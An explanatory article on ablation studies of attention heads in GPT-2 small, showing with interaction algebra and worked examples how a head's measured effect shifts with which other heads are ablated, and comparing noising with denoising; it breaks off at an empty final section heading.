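# How an attention head's measured effect depends on what else is ablated

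## What does it mean to ablate a head in a given context?

An attention head is one of several parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Heads move information between positions in a text: a head at work on the last word of a sentence can fetch a name from near the beginning. To find out what a particular head contributes to some behaviour, researchers ablate it. They replace its output with an uninformative value, run the model again and compare the two results. The comparison depends on more than the head, because other components run at the same time, and in many experiments the researchers have already ablated some of those as well. The set of other components left working during the measurement is the head's context. (The word does not refer to the text of the prompt.)

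Researchers have studied these effects most closely in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, it is tiny by current standards, but it remains a standard test case. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe one name-completion task in this model as the most common benchmark for methods that try to locate the components behind a behaviour.

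### What a head reads and writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and every layer then adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to another.

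A head "reads" the stream by multiplying it by learned matrices. From the vector x_j at each position it computes a key and a value, and from the vector x_i at the position where it is working it computes a query. The match between the query and each key sets an attention weight A_ij, and the weights over all available positions sum to one. The head's output at position i is then

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

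and "writing" means adding this output to the stream at position i. Queries and keys determine where the head attends. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add, so none of them receives what the others have just written. Between the attention layers sit MLPs, small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position, a step known as layer normalisation, and converts it into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

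A head in layer 9 receives a sum that includes the outputs of all heads in layers 0 to 8. Ablating one of those earlier heads changes the input to layer 9, so the later head's output may change even though its weights stay the same. Elhage and colleagues separate the routes by which this happens. The ablation changes where the later head attends if the earlier head's output feeds the later head's query or key, and changes what the later head copies if that output feeds its value.

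Neither change is inevitable. Each head uses a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily have no effect on each other. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, most heads had no substantial connection of this kind. Layer normalisation adds a weaker coupling. Its scale depends on the whole vector, so removing any one contribution slightly changes the weight of all the rest.

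### Ablation and its replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the general procedure for ablating a component: the model runs normally up to that component, the component's output is replaced with another value, and everything afterwards is computed from there. All later components then receive the replacement, but the model's weights stay the same. A narrower intervention gives the replacement to only one later component, while the others still receive the original output.

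Researchers replace a head's output with one of several values. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt. Gaussian-noise ablation uses its output from a run with random noise added to the token embeddings. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes. Mean and resample ablation avoid much of this problem. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. For example, if a head always outputs some name, mean ablation removes which name it was but keeps the fact that it was a name. The choice of value can change the measured effect, so a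 comparison between contexts has to keep it fixed.

### The task and the score

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt names two people, repeats one name and stops where the other should come next, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. To solve any of these prompts, it is enough to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

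Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size puts the odds between the two names at about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". The correct name beat the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are not names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because it uses a stricter count that requires "Mary" to beat every other token, not just "John".

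Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to the alternatives because it is close to linear in the residual stream. If a head always adds 1 to the logit difference, its score is 1 whatever the other components are doing, at least up to layer normalisation. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. This makes the logit difference better for comparing contexts, because each context starts from a different baseline. If the score were a probability, a head that contributed exactly the same amount to the logits every time would still appear to change. However, the logit difference can rise either because the correct name's logit rose or because the wrong name's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when a model favours the wrong name, indiscriminate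 damage to the model can look like an improvement, so they recommend checking the two logits separately.

### Direct and total effect

Ablating a head can change the model's output directly or through later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define both effects for a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect*. To measure the total effect, they replace a component's output and let every later component recompute. To measure the direct effect, they replace the same output but hold every other component at its value from the original run, so the change reaches the logits only along the residual stream.

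A head's direct and total effects can differ greatly. The model takes its prediction from the final position, so a head that writes at an earlier position has no direct effect. It can affect the prediction only through later heads that carry its output forward, but its total effect may still be large.

Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with a technique they call path patching. Their definition of a direct effect is slightly looser because they froze all the other attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so a head's influence on the output through an MLP still counted as direct. They first found the heads with the largest direct effects on the logit difference, then traced backwards to the heads that fed into those.

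### One prompt through the circuit

The search ended with 26 heads in seven roles. A circuit is a set of components proposed as sufficient for a behaviour. A head's label usually gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Role | Heads | Position in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" |
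| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" |

In the prompt about Mary and John, the previous-token heads record in the residual stream at "went" that the previous token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John" and write a signal about its position. The induction heads write a similar signal by attending to "went", the position whose preceding token matches the current one. They can do this only because the previous-token heads have already changed the keys at "went".

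All of that happens at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at "to". At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and carry the duplication signal into the queries of the name-mover heads. The S stands for the subject, John, and these heads lower the name-movers' attention to him. The name-movers then put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copy her name towards the output.

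The name-movers depend strongly on this signal. When Wang and colleagues inserted S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name-movers, though intact, copied "John".

The two remaining groups are the negative and backup name-movers. The negative name-movers also attend to names but lower the logits of the names they attend to, which reduces the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident, so that it avoids a high training loss when it is wrong. The backup name-movers do little while the ordinary name-movers are intact, but considerably more after those heads are ablated.

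The account is incomplete. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns than their labels suggest, and the researchers did not ablate the MLPs or establish what they contribute. But when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its mean output over a set of reference prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Those prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and the means contained no information about the answer.

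### The effect of a head in a context

Write M for the full set of heads and K for any subset of it. Let v(K) be the average logit difference when the heads in K work and all the others are ablated. MLPs, embeddings and layer normalisation stay on in every case. The effect of a head h that belongs to K is

e(h; K) = v(K) − v(K without h).

A positive value means that the head raises the score in that context, and a negative value means that it lowers it. This is a total effect: after the ablation of h, any later head in K recomputes from its changed input. (Readers who go to Wang and colleagues' paper will find F(C) for the score of a circuit and K for the heads they *removed*, the reverse of the usage here.)

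Comparing two contexts shows the effect of context only if everything else in v stays the same: the prompts, the replacement value, and the positions at which the ablation applies. Studies differ in which positions they ablate. Wang and colleagues treat a head at one token position as a separate unit, so a head can belong to their circuit at the token "to" and be ablated everywhere else. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablate each head at all positions at once.

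Three contexts recur in the experiments. The most common is the intact model, where e(h; M) is the loss from ablating h alone. The second is a circuit C, with all the other heads ablated. In an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper, the circuit scores 2.62 with head 9.9 and 2.26 without it, so e(9.9; C) is 0.36. The third and smallest context is a circuit inside C. With 9.9 already ablated, ablating 10.0 lowers the score from 2.26 to 1.91, so the effect of 10.0 in that smaller circuit is 0.35. These scores can be compared with each other but not with every score in the paper, since the main text gives 3.10 for the whole circuit.

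The central question is when a head's effect in one context, e(h; K1), predicts its effect in a context K2 contained in K1, e(h; K2). How closely the two effects must match depends on how a researcher will use the prediction. To forecast how much a reduced model will lose, the effect must have the same value in both contexts. To choose which heads to keep, the effects only need to rank heads in the same order, and to decide whether a head helps or harms, the effect only needs to have the same sign.

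Heimersheim and Nanda describe two kinds of ablation experiment. Exploratory experiments ablate components one at a time across the whole model to see which ones matter. Confirmatory experiments ablate many at once to check that the components left intact are enough. Researchers routinely rank components using the first kind of experiment, then use that ranking to draw conclusions about the second. McGrath and colleagues ran into the difficulty with this inference while trying to automate such a search, and cautioned that the total effect used to pick components does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network.

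A single head in a 26-head circuit has 2^25 contexts (more than 33 million) within that circuit alone, which is too many to measure.

Even the sign of an effect can change with what else is ablated, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. They ablated the 118 heads of GPT-2 small outside the IOI circuit as a group, using outputs from prompts with three unrelated names, on 1,000 pairs of prompts. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was working and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. From the first figure alone, a researcher would count these heads as useful, but with the circuit ablated they push the answer towards "John".

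## How does interaction change a head's effect?

If every head added a fixed amount to the logit difference, its effect would be the same in every context. A context shift requires an interaction, meaning a part of several heads' joint effect that is missing from the sum of their separate effects. Möbius inversion, a standard result in combinatorics, splits the score of any reduced model into parts of this kind and shows which parts disappear when a researcher ablates a given head.

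### Splitting the score into terms

Let v(K) again be the average logit difference when the heads in K work and all others are ablated. Assign a term m(T) to every set of heads T, chosen so that the score of any K is the sum of the terms for all the sets inside it:

v(K) = Σ m(T), over all T ⊆ K.

This requirement fixes the terms one by one, starting with the smallest sets. The empty set's term is the score with every head ablated. The term for a single head is what it adds to that score on its own. For a pair g and h, the term is whatever remains after the smaller ones: m(gh) = v(gh) − v(g) − v(h) + v(∅). In general,

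m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|A|) v(A), over all A ⊆ T,

where |T| is the number of heads in T. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 2^144 terms, so nobody can compute them all. They are useful for working out what an ablation does.

Ablating h deletes every term whose set contains h and leaves the others alone. The effect of h is therefore the sum of the deleted terms:

e(h; K) = Σ m(T), over all T ⊆ K that contain h.

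Now compare a context K1 with a smaller context K2 inside it, where h belongs to both. The sum for K2 lacks every term that contains h together with at least one of the removed heads. Counting a shift as the effect in the smaller context minus the effect in the larger one,

e(h; K2) − e(h; K1) = −Σ m(T), over all T ⊆ K1 that contain h and at least one removed head.

These terms are subtracted because the smaller context lacks them. Removing positive terms lowers the effect of h, and removing negative terms raises it. The term m(h) contains no other head, so it is part of the effect in every context.

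These equations hold for any network and any score, so they don't support any particular mechanism. The terms also depend on how the researcher defines v, so a different replacement value, set of prompts or score gives different terms for the same heads.

Some of the terms appear even in a simplified transformer that has no MLPs, keeps its attention weights and layer normalisation fixed, and has heads ablated by replacing their outputs with zeros. Each head is then a linear map, and the logits are a sum over routes from the embeddings to the output. A route through one head in layer 2 and another in layer 5 disappears if either head is ablated, so it contributes to the term for that pair. Two heads in the same layer share no route, so they have no joint term. In a real model they can still interact, because later attention patterns, MLPs and layer normalisation combine their outputs non-linearly.

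### A worked example with three heads

Consider an invented model with an S-inhibition head s, a name-mover a and a backup head b. Its scores are as follows.

| Name-mover a | Backup b | Score with s working | Score with s ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 2.5 | 0 |
| working | ablated | 2.0 | 0 |
| ablated | working | 1.5 | 0 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 |

The effect of b is 0.5 in the full set (2.5 − 2.0), 1.5 with a ablated, and 0 with s ablated. A researcher who measured b only in the full set would underestimate its effect threefold for the model with a ablated, and would wrongly expect it to have an effect in the model with s ablated.

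Only three terms differ from zero:

- m(sa) = 2
- m(sb) = 1.5
- m(sab) = 2.5 − 2 − 1.5 = −1

The two positive terms reflect that a and b each depend on the signal from s. The negative term reflects the overlap between a and b, which together raise the score by less than 3.5.

These terms reproduce all three effects of b. In the full set, the nonzero terms that contain b are m(sb) and m(sab), which sum to 0.5. Ablating a removes m(sab), so b's effect becomes 1.5. Ablating s removes both terms, so b's effect becomes 0. Since m(b) is 0, b's effect in any context comes entirely from interaction.

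Shifts do not add up either. Removing a alone raises b's effect by 1.0 and removing s alone lowers it by 0.5, which sum to a rise of 0.5. Removing both lowers b's effect by 0.5, to zero, because b cannot take over from a without s.

### Joint damage and the context shift

For two heads, there is a simple way to measure the shift. Take heads g and h in a context K, ablate them together, and subtract the two separate damages from the joint damage. The result is

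v(K without g) + v(K without h) − v(K) − v(K without g and h).

The same four scores can be grouped differently:

[v(K without g) − v(K without g and h)] − [v(K) − v(K without h)].

The first bracket is the effect of h with g ablated, and the second is the effect of h with g working. Joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages therefore equals the context shift exactly. (For small, continuous changes to the two heads' outputs, the same comparison measures the curvature of the score.)

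The expression is symmetric in g and h, so ablating either head changes the other's effect by the same amount. In the example, the damage is 1.0 from ablating a alone, 0.5 from ablating b alone, and 2.5 from ablating both. The joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages by 1.0, so each head's effect rises by 1.0 when the other is ablated, from 1.0 to 2.0 for a and from 0.5 to 1.5 for b. For s and b, the joint damage is also 2.5, but the separate damages sum to 3.0, so each head's effect falls by 0.5 when the other is ablated.

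Testing whether two heads interact requires the circuit's score with neither head ablated, with each ablated alone, and with both ablated. Wang and colleagues' appendix can't show whether heads 9.9 and 10.0 interact, because it omits the score with only 10.0 ablated.

The identity also applies to groups of heads. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit fell by 2.52, from 1.44 to −1.08, when the circuit was ablated. It follows that ablating both groups together does 2.52 less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, and that the circuit's effect is 2.52 smaller when the other heads are ablated.

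With three or more heads, the total damage can hide interactions of opposite sign. Ablating s, a and b together causes damage of 2.5, well below the 4.0 sum of their separate damages. But ablating only a and b causes more damage than the sum of their separate damages.

### Additive, OR and AND pairs

Three idealised pairs show the range of possibilities. The score depends only on which of the two heads work.

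| Pair | Neither | Only g | Only h | Both | Separate damages | Joint damage | Joint minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |

In an additive pair, the effect of h is 1 whether or not g is ablated. In an OR pair, either head is enough to produce the behaviour, so ablating one has no effect, but then ablating the other destroys the behaviour. In an AND pair, both heads are necessary, so the first ablation destroys the behaviour and the second has no further effect.

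*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same three types, calling the additive one ADDER, to describe how several components feed a later one. A circuit needs only one of the connections into each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so a search for small, accurate circuits can discard the others, even though they would matter if the one it kept were ablated.

Measured pairs usually fall between these extremes, and whether joint damage is above or below the sum of the separate damages does not by itself establish the logic. Suppose a name-mover alone gives a score of 2, and a negative name-mover lowers it to 1.5 by suppressing the name-mover's output. Ablating the name-mover reduces the score to 0, whether or not the negative head is also ablated. The damage is 1.5 from ablating the name-mover, −0.5 from ablating the negative head, and 1.5 from ablating both.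 The joint damage exceeds the sum of 1.0, as in an OR pair, but neither head can replace the other.

### Why "synergy" and "redundancy" have opposite meanings

Many papers use "synergy" or "redundancy" for the sign of an interaction, but they assign the words in opposite ways. Some researchers start with both components working and compare the damage from ablating both with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Others start with both components ablated and compare the gain from restoring both with the sum of the gains from restoring each alone. Both methods use the same four scores, but their results have opposite signs. For example, an AND pair scores 1 when both components work and 0 otherwise. Ablating both does 1 unit of damage, while the separate damages sum to 2. Restoring both gains 1, while the separate gains sum to 0.

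| Pair | Joint damage | Joint gain | Label when adding damage | Label when adding gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | above the sum | below the sum | synergy | redundancy |
| AND | below the sum | above the sum | redundancy | synergy |

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in six medical language models, first separately and then together. In one of the models, AlphaMed-8B, the separate losses summed to 7.628 and the joint loss was 5.822. They call this difference of −1.806 redundancy, though it comes from a single unreplicated measurement. By the identity above, the heads' effect was 1.806 smaller once the neurons were ablated. If the heads and neurons had been compensating for each other, the heads' effect would have grown.

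In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit and scored each pair on the largest synergy and the largest redundancy it showed in any context. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. This fits an AND relationship, since the S-inhibition heads carry forward what the induction head writes. The only pair of a duplicate-token head and an induction head scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy, which fits the two heads writing similar signals at the second "John".

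A pair of heads can have both a synergy score and a redundancy score, because the sign of its interaction may depend on which other heads are working. Pairs of name-movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues use a three-way XOR function to prove that pair scores also have a more basic limit.

The labels can lead to mistaken conclusions about mechanism. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports joint ablations of three internal features in a model of cell biology. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and 0.14% were larger. The paper calls the first pattern redundancy and the second synergy, and concludes that the model has no higher-order gates that need several features at once. That does not follow, because such a gate is an AND gate, and ablating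 its inputs together does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar inference about a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. Ablating two first-layer heads, L0H1 and L0H2, together caused damage of 0.732, while the damage from ablating each separately summed to 2.244. They call this redundancy and explain that when one head is ablated, the other partly compensates. But compensation would make the remaining head more important and push the joint damage above the sum.

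There is also reason to doubt that number, because it matches the damage from ablating L0H2 alone. The sums that Rai and Ganguly report for different pairs imply separate damages of about 1.51 for L0H1 and 0.73 for L0H2. In all four of their same-layer pairs, the joint damage matches one head's separate damage to within rounding, and this happens in none of the pairs from different layers. Ablating only one head whenever two shared a layer would produce exactly this pattern. The pairs from different layers are more informative. Ablating L0H1 and L1H3 together did 2.570 of damage, while their separate damages add up to 3.011. L1H3 is in the next layer and receives a strong signal from L0H1, so the difference is consistent with L1H3 depending partly on L0H1.

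Some measures of redundancy do not depend on the sign of an interaction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures redundancy in models that answer questions about images by counting the answers that change when a group of heads is ablated but not when any single head is. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when a group of 21 heads was ablated did not change when any one of those heads was ablated alone. Heads whose effects are additive can produce the same result. For example, if an answer changes only when its margin falls by at least 2, and each of three heads contributes exactly 1 to that margin, ablating all three will change the answer but ablating any one will not.

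*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) assigns its labels by applying information theory to observations of the model as it responds to prompts, and only then tests them by ablation. Other papers avoid the two words. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes groups of heads as overlapping when their separate damages add up to more than the joint damage. The clearest description is whether the joint damage is above or below the sum of the separate damages.

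### What measurements in the intact model can miss

A perfectly dormant backup is one side of an OR pair, so ablating it changes nothing while the main head works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves two propositions about the search for such heads. In this search, a researcher picks a primary set P, such as the three name-movers in the IOI circuit, then looks for heads that become more important once P is ablated.

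The first proposition by Gong and colleagues concerns scores that use only three kinds of information about each head in the intact model: its activation, the derivative of the model's output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the head alone. They prove that a backup head and an irrelevant head can match on all three and still behave differently after P is ablated. Any such score must give these two heads the same value.

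The proof constructs a model in which this happens. Let q be 1 when P works and 0 when it is ablated. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have activation 1, which ablation sets to 0. The model's support for the correct answer is

q + (1 − q)x_b,

where x_b is the activation of b. The activation of n does not appear in the formula.

With P working, q is 1 and the formula gives 1 whatever x_b is. Ablating b or n changes nothing, and the derivative is 0 for both, so their records are identical. With P ablated, q is 0 and the formula reduces to x_b, so the backup now supplies all the support that P did. Ablating b then lowers the result by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

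This proves that such a case is possible, but it does not show how often one occurs in trained models. A real backup may have some effect in the intact model, as b does in the three-head example, and a score could reflect that effect. The proposition also leaves out information relating heads to each other, such as whether a candidate is active on the same prompts as the name-movers. How large the problem is in practice has to be measured. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues found that comparing each head before and after removing the primary set identified the backups far better than standard intact-model scores did.

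Their second proposition explains what that comparison measures. It uses another set of interaction terms, this time starting from the intact model. Let D(A) be the damage from ablating a set A in the intact model, and define terms I(T) so that

D(A) = Σ I(T), over all non-empty T ⊆ A.

For one head, I(h) is the ordinary effect of ablating it in the intact model. For two, I(gh) is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages. The proposition states that for any head u outside P,

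e(u; M without P) − e(u; M) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), over all non-empty R ⊆ P.

The proof starts from the effect of u after P is ablated, which is D(P ∪ {u}) − D(P). Every term without u appears in both damages and cancels, leaving I(u) and the terms that join u to some part of P. Subtracting I(u), the effect of u in the intact model, gives the result. Gong and colleagues prove it for the model's full set of logits, and the same algebra applies to the logit difference.

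If P contains three heads, the shift is the sum of seven interactions: three between u and one primary head, three among u and two primary heads, and one among all four heads. Researchers can measure this sum without measuring each interaction separately, which takes 284 evaluations of the model on the prompt set to score all 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, two for each candidate and two shared by all candidates. Measuring only the pairwise interactions would mean ablating 423 candidate–primary pairs, and would miss the higher-order interactions.

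I(T) and m(T) come from the same scores but use different starting points. Each I(T) is the sum of m(T′) over every set T′ that contains T, with the sign reversed when T has an even number of heads. In the three-head example, m(ab) is 0 because neither a nor b does anything without s, while I(ab) is 1 because they overlap when s works. Whether two heads interact therefore depends on whether the remaining heads are working during the test.

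The example also shows that measuring only the sum can hide individual interactions. When P contains a and s, the shift for b is I(ab) + I(sb) + I(sab) = 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which does not show that b can back up a. Interactions could also cancel completely, so a shift of zero does not prove that u is independent of every head in P.

Gong and colleagues rank candidates by how much the size of their effect grows. They calculate that size from squared changes in the logits, weighted by the intact model's output probabilities. Squaring removes the effect's direction. If the effect were a single number, a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 would score 1.5² − 0.5² = 2, and so would a move from 0.5 to −1.5. A high score means that a head has more influence after the primary set is ablated, but only a separate check on the logit difference can show whether the head restores the correct answer or works against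 it.

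## Does an effect measured with the rest corrupted match the effect in the intact model?

Gong and colleagues changed a head's context by ablating a few other heads. Corrupting everything except the head under study changes its context far more. Two standard experiments differ in this way, since noising corrupts a head in the intact model and denoising restores it in the corrupted model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the exact relation between the two results and test how well they agree.

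### Four runs of the model

Noising and denoising both need a pair of prompts. The model answers the clean prompt correctly, and a corrupted version changes something the answer depends on, such as the names. In noising, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives head h the output it had on the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt and h gets its clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

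Noising is resample ablation in the intact model, so it gives e(h; M). Denoising gives the effect of h while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt. Comparing the two effects takes four runs. Y(rest, head) is the logit difference between the two names from the clean prompt in every run, with each argument set to 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

| Run | Rest of the model | Head h | Score |
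|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no replacement | clean | clean | Y(1,1) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y(1,0) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y(0,1) |
| Corrupted prompt, no replacement | corrupted | corrupted | Y(0,0) |

The two effects are

noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

denoising effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

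The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. The algebra is the same as for two heads, with the rest of the model in place of the second head. The sign of the interaction shows whether head h has a larger effect when the rest is clean (positive) or corrupted (negative).

Here, "the rest" means whatever reaches the later layers without passing through h, which is the residual stream that h read from and the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass. Every transformer has one because heads only add to the stream. The components after h recompute their outputs, as they do for any total effect.

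The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four terms for medical exposures, under the name "mediated interaction". Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE), but Judea Pearl, who defined the NIE in 2001, used that name for the denoising effect. A footnote in the follow-up paper, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), explains the mismatch.

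### Interaction as curvature

Treat everything after the head as one function Ψ that turns the residual stream z into a score. Between the two prompts, the head's output moves by a vector δ_h and the bypass moves by a vector δ_b. The four runs then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with those two sides. The noising effect is the change in Ψ along the head's side with the bypass clean, and the denoising effect is the change along the parallel side with the bypass corrupted. These can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the head's direction changes as the bypass moves. Second derivatives measure such changes in slope, and integrating them over the parallelogram gives

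interaction = δ_hᵀ H̄ δ_b,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_h‖ · ‖δ_b‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The size of the interaction is therefore at most the product of the distance the head's output moves, the distance the bypass moves, and the greatest curvature of Ψ in the region between the four runs.

Small movements bring the denoising and noising effects closer together, as a function of one number shows. Let Ψ(z) = z², and let z be 1 on the corrupted prompt. If the head and the bypass each add 1, the denoising effect is 2² − 1² = 3 and the noising effect is 3² − 2² = 5, so the interaction is 2. If each adds only 0.1, the effects are 0.21 and 0.23, and the interaction is 0.02. The interaction shrinks 100-fold while the effects shrink only about 14-fold and 22-fold, because the interaction depends on the product of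 the two amounts added.

The interaction is exactly zero if either the head's output or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of changing each one add, as they do for any linear function. A researcher learns nothing from agreement between the two experiments when the head's output does not change, because the head then has no effect in either.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction in six IOI heads by gradually moving each head's replacement output from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when the bypass movement stays fixed and the curvature varies little. But the bound is only an upper limit, because a head's output can move far in a direction where Ψ is almost linear and produce hardly any interaction.

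### Why close prompt pairs agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by ranking all the heads of a model by average noising effect, then by average denoising effect, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | What the corrupted prompt changes | Rank correlation |
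|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | swaps the two names | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | a gendered word | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | a year's last two digits | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | puts in three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | puts in three unrelated names | 0.15 |
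| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | a year's last two digits | 0.10 |

(In Greater-Than, the model reads that an event lasted from, say, 1732 to 17__ and has to complete the second year with a larger number.)

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative because only the corruption differs between them. Swapping the names keeps the prompts close, so the outputs of the heads and their bypasses change less and the interaction stays small. The interaction depends on how much those outputs change and how nonlinear the later computation is over that range, rather than on how many words are edited. A Greater-Than pair differs only in the ending of one year, but its correlation is about as low as that for IOI prompts with three new names.

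Correlations on the last two tasks fell further in larger models, but not steadily with size, since the lowest value for IOI came from GPT-2 medium rather than GPT-2 XL. A correlation across all heads gives the many heads with almost no effect as much weight as the few important ones, so a low value alone does not show that the two measures disagree about the important heads. For IOI, the results by role show whether they do.

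An older result fits the explanation. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed a pronoun from "she" to "he" in sentences about two people with different jobs, and replaced attention weights in several versions of GPT-2. The total effect of the new pronoun was close to the sum of the effect through the heads and the effect around them. The researchers found this surprising because the model is non-linear, and noted that the sum holds only if there is no interaction. The effect of replacing all heads together was also close to the sum of the single-head effects, differing by at most 11.3%.

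Their experiment on neurons gave a very different result. When they changed words like "nurse" to "man", the combined effect of all neurons in GPT-2 small was 112.3, while the effects of the neurons taken one at a time summed to 4.0. Part of that gap arises because Vig and colleagues measured effects with a ratio of two probabilities, and effects that add in logits multiply in such a ratio. When the effects are small, as with the pronouns, multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer.

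Close pairs make the choice between noising and denoising almost irrelevant, but they also hide the effects of some heads. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. A prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so much of what these heads detect is present in both prompts.

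*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem for denoising. When only the second "John" was corrupted, denoising missed at least two of the three name-movers. When the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted instead, it found name-movers and negative name-movers but no S-inhibition heads.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a circuit, so that the confirmatory test varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. On the evidence above, a head's effect depends most on the rest of the model when the changes are wide. A ranking of heads based on narrow changes may therefore be a poor guide to their effects in the confirmatory test.

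### Compiled models have almost no interaction

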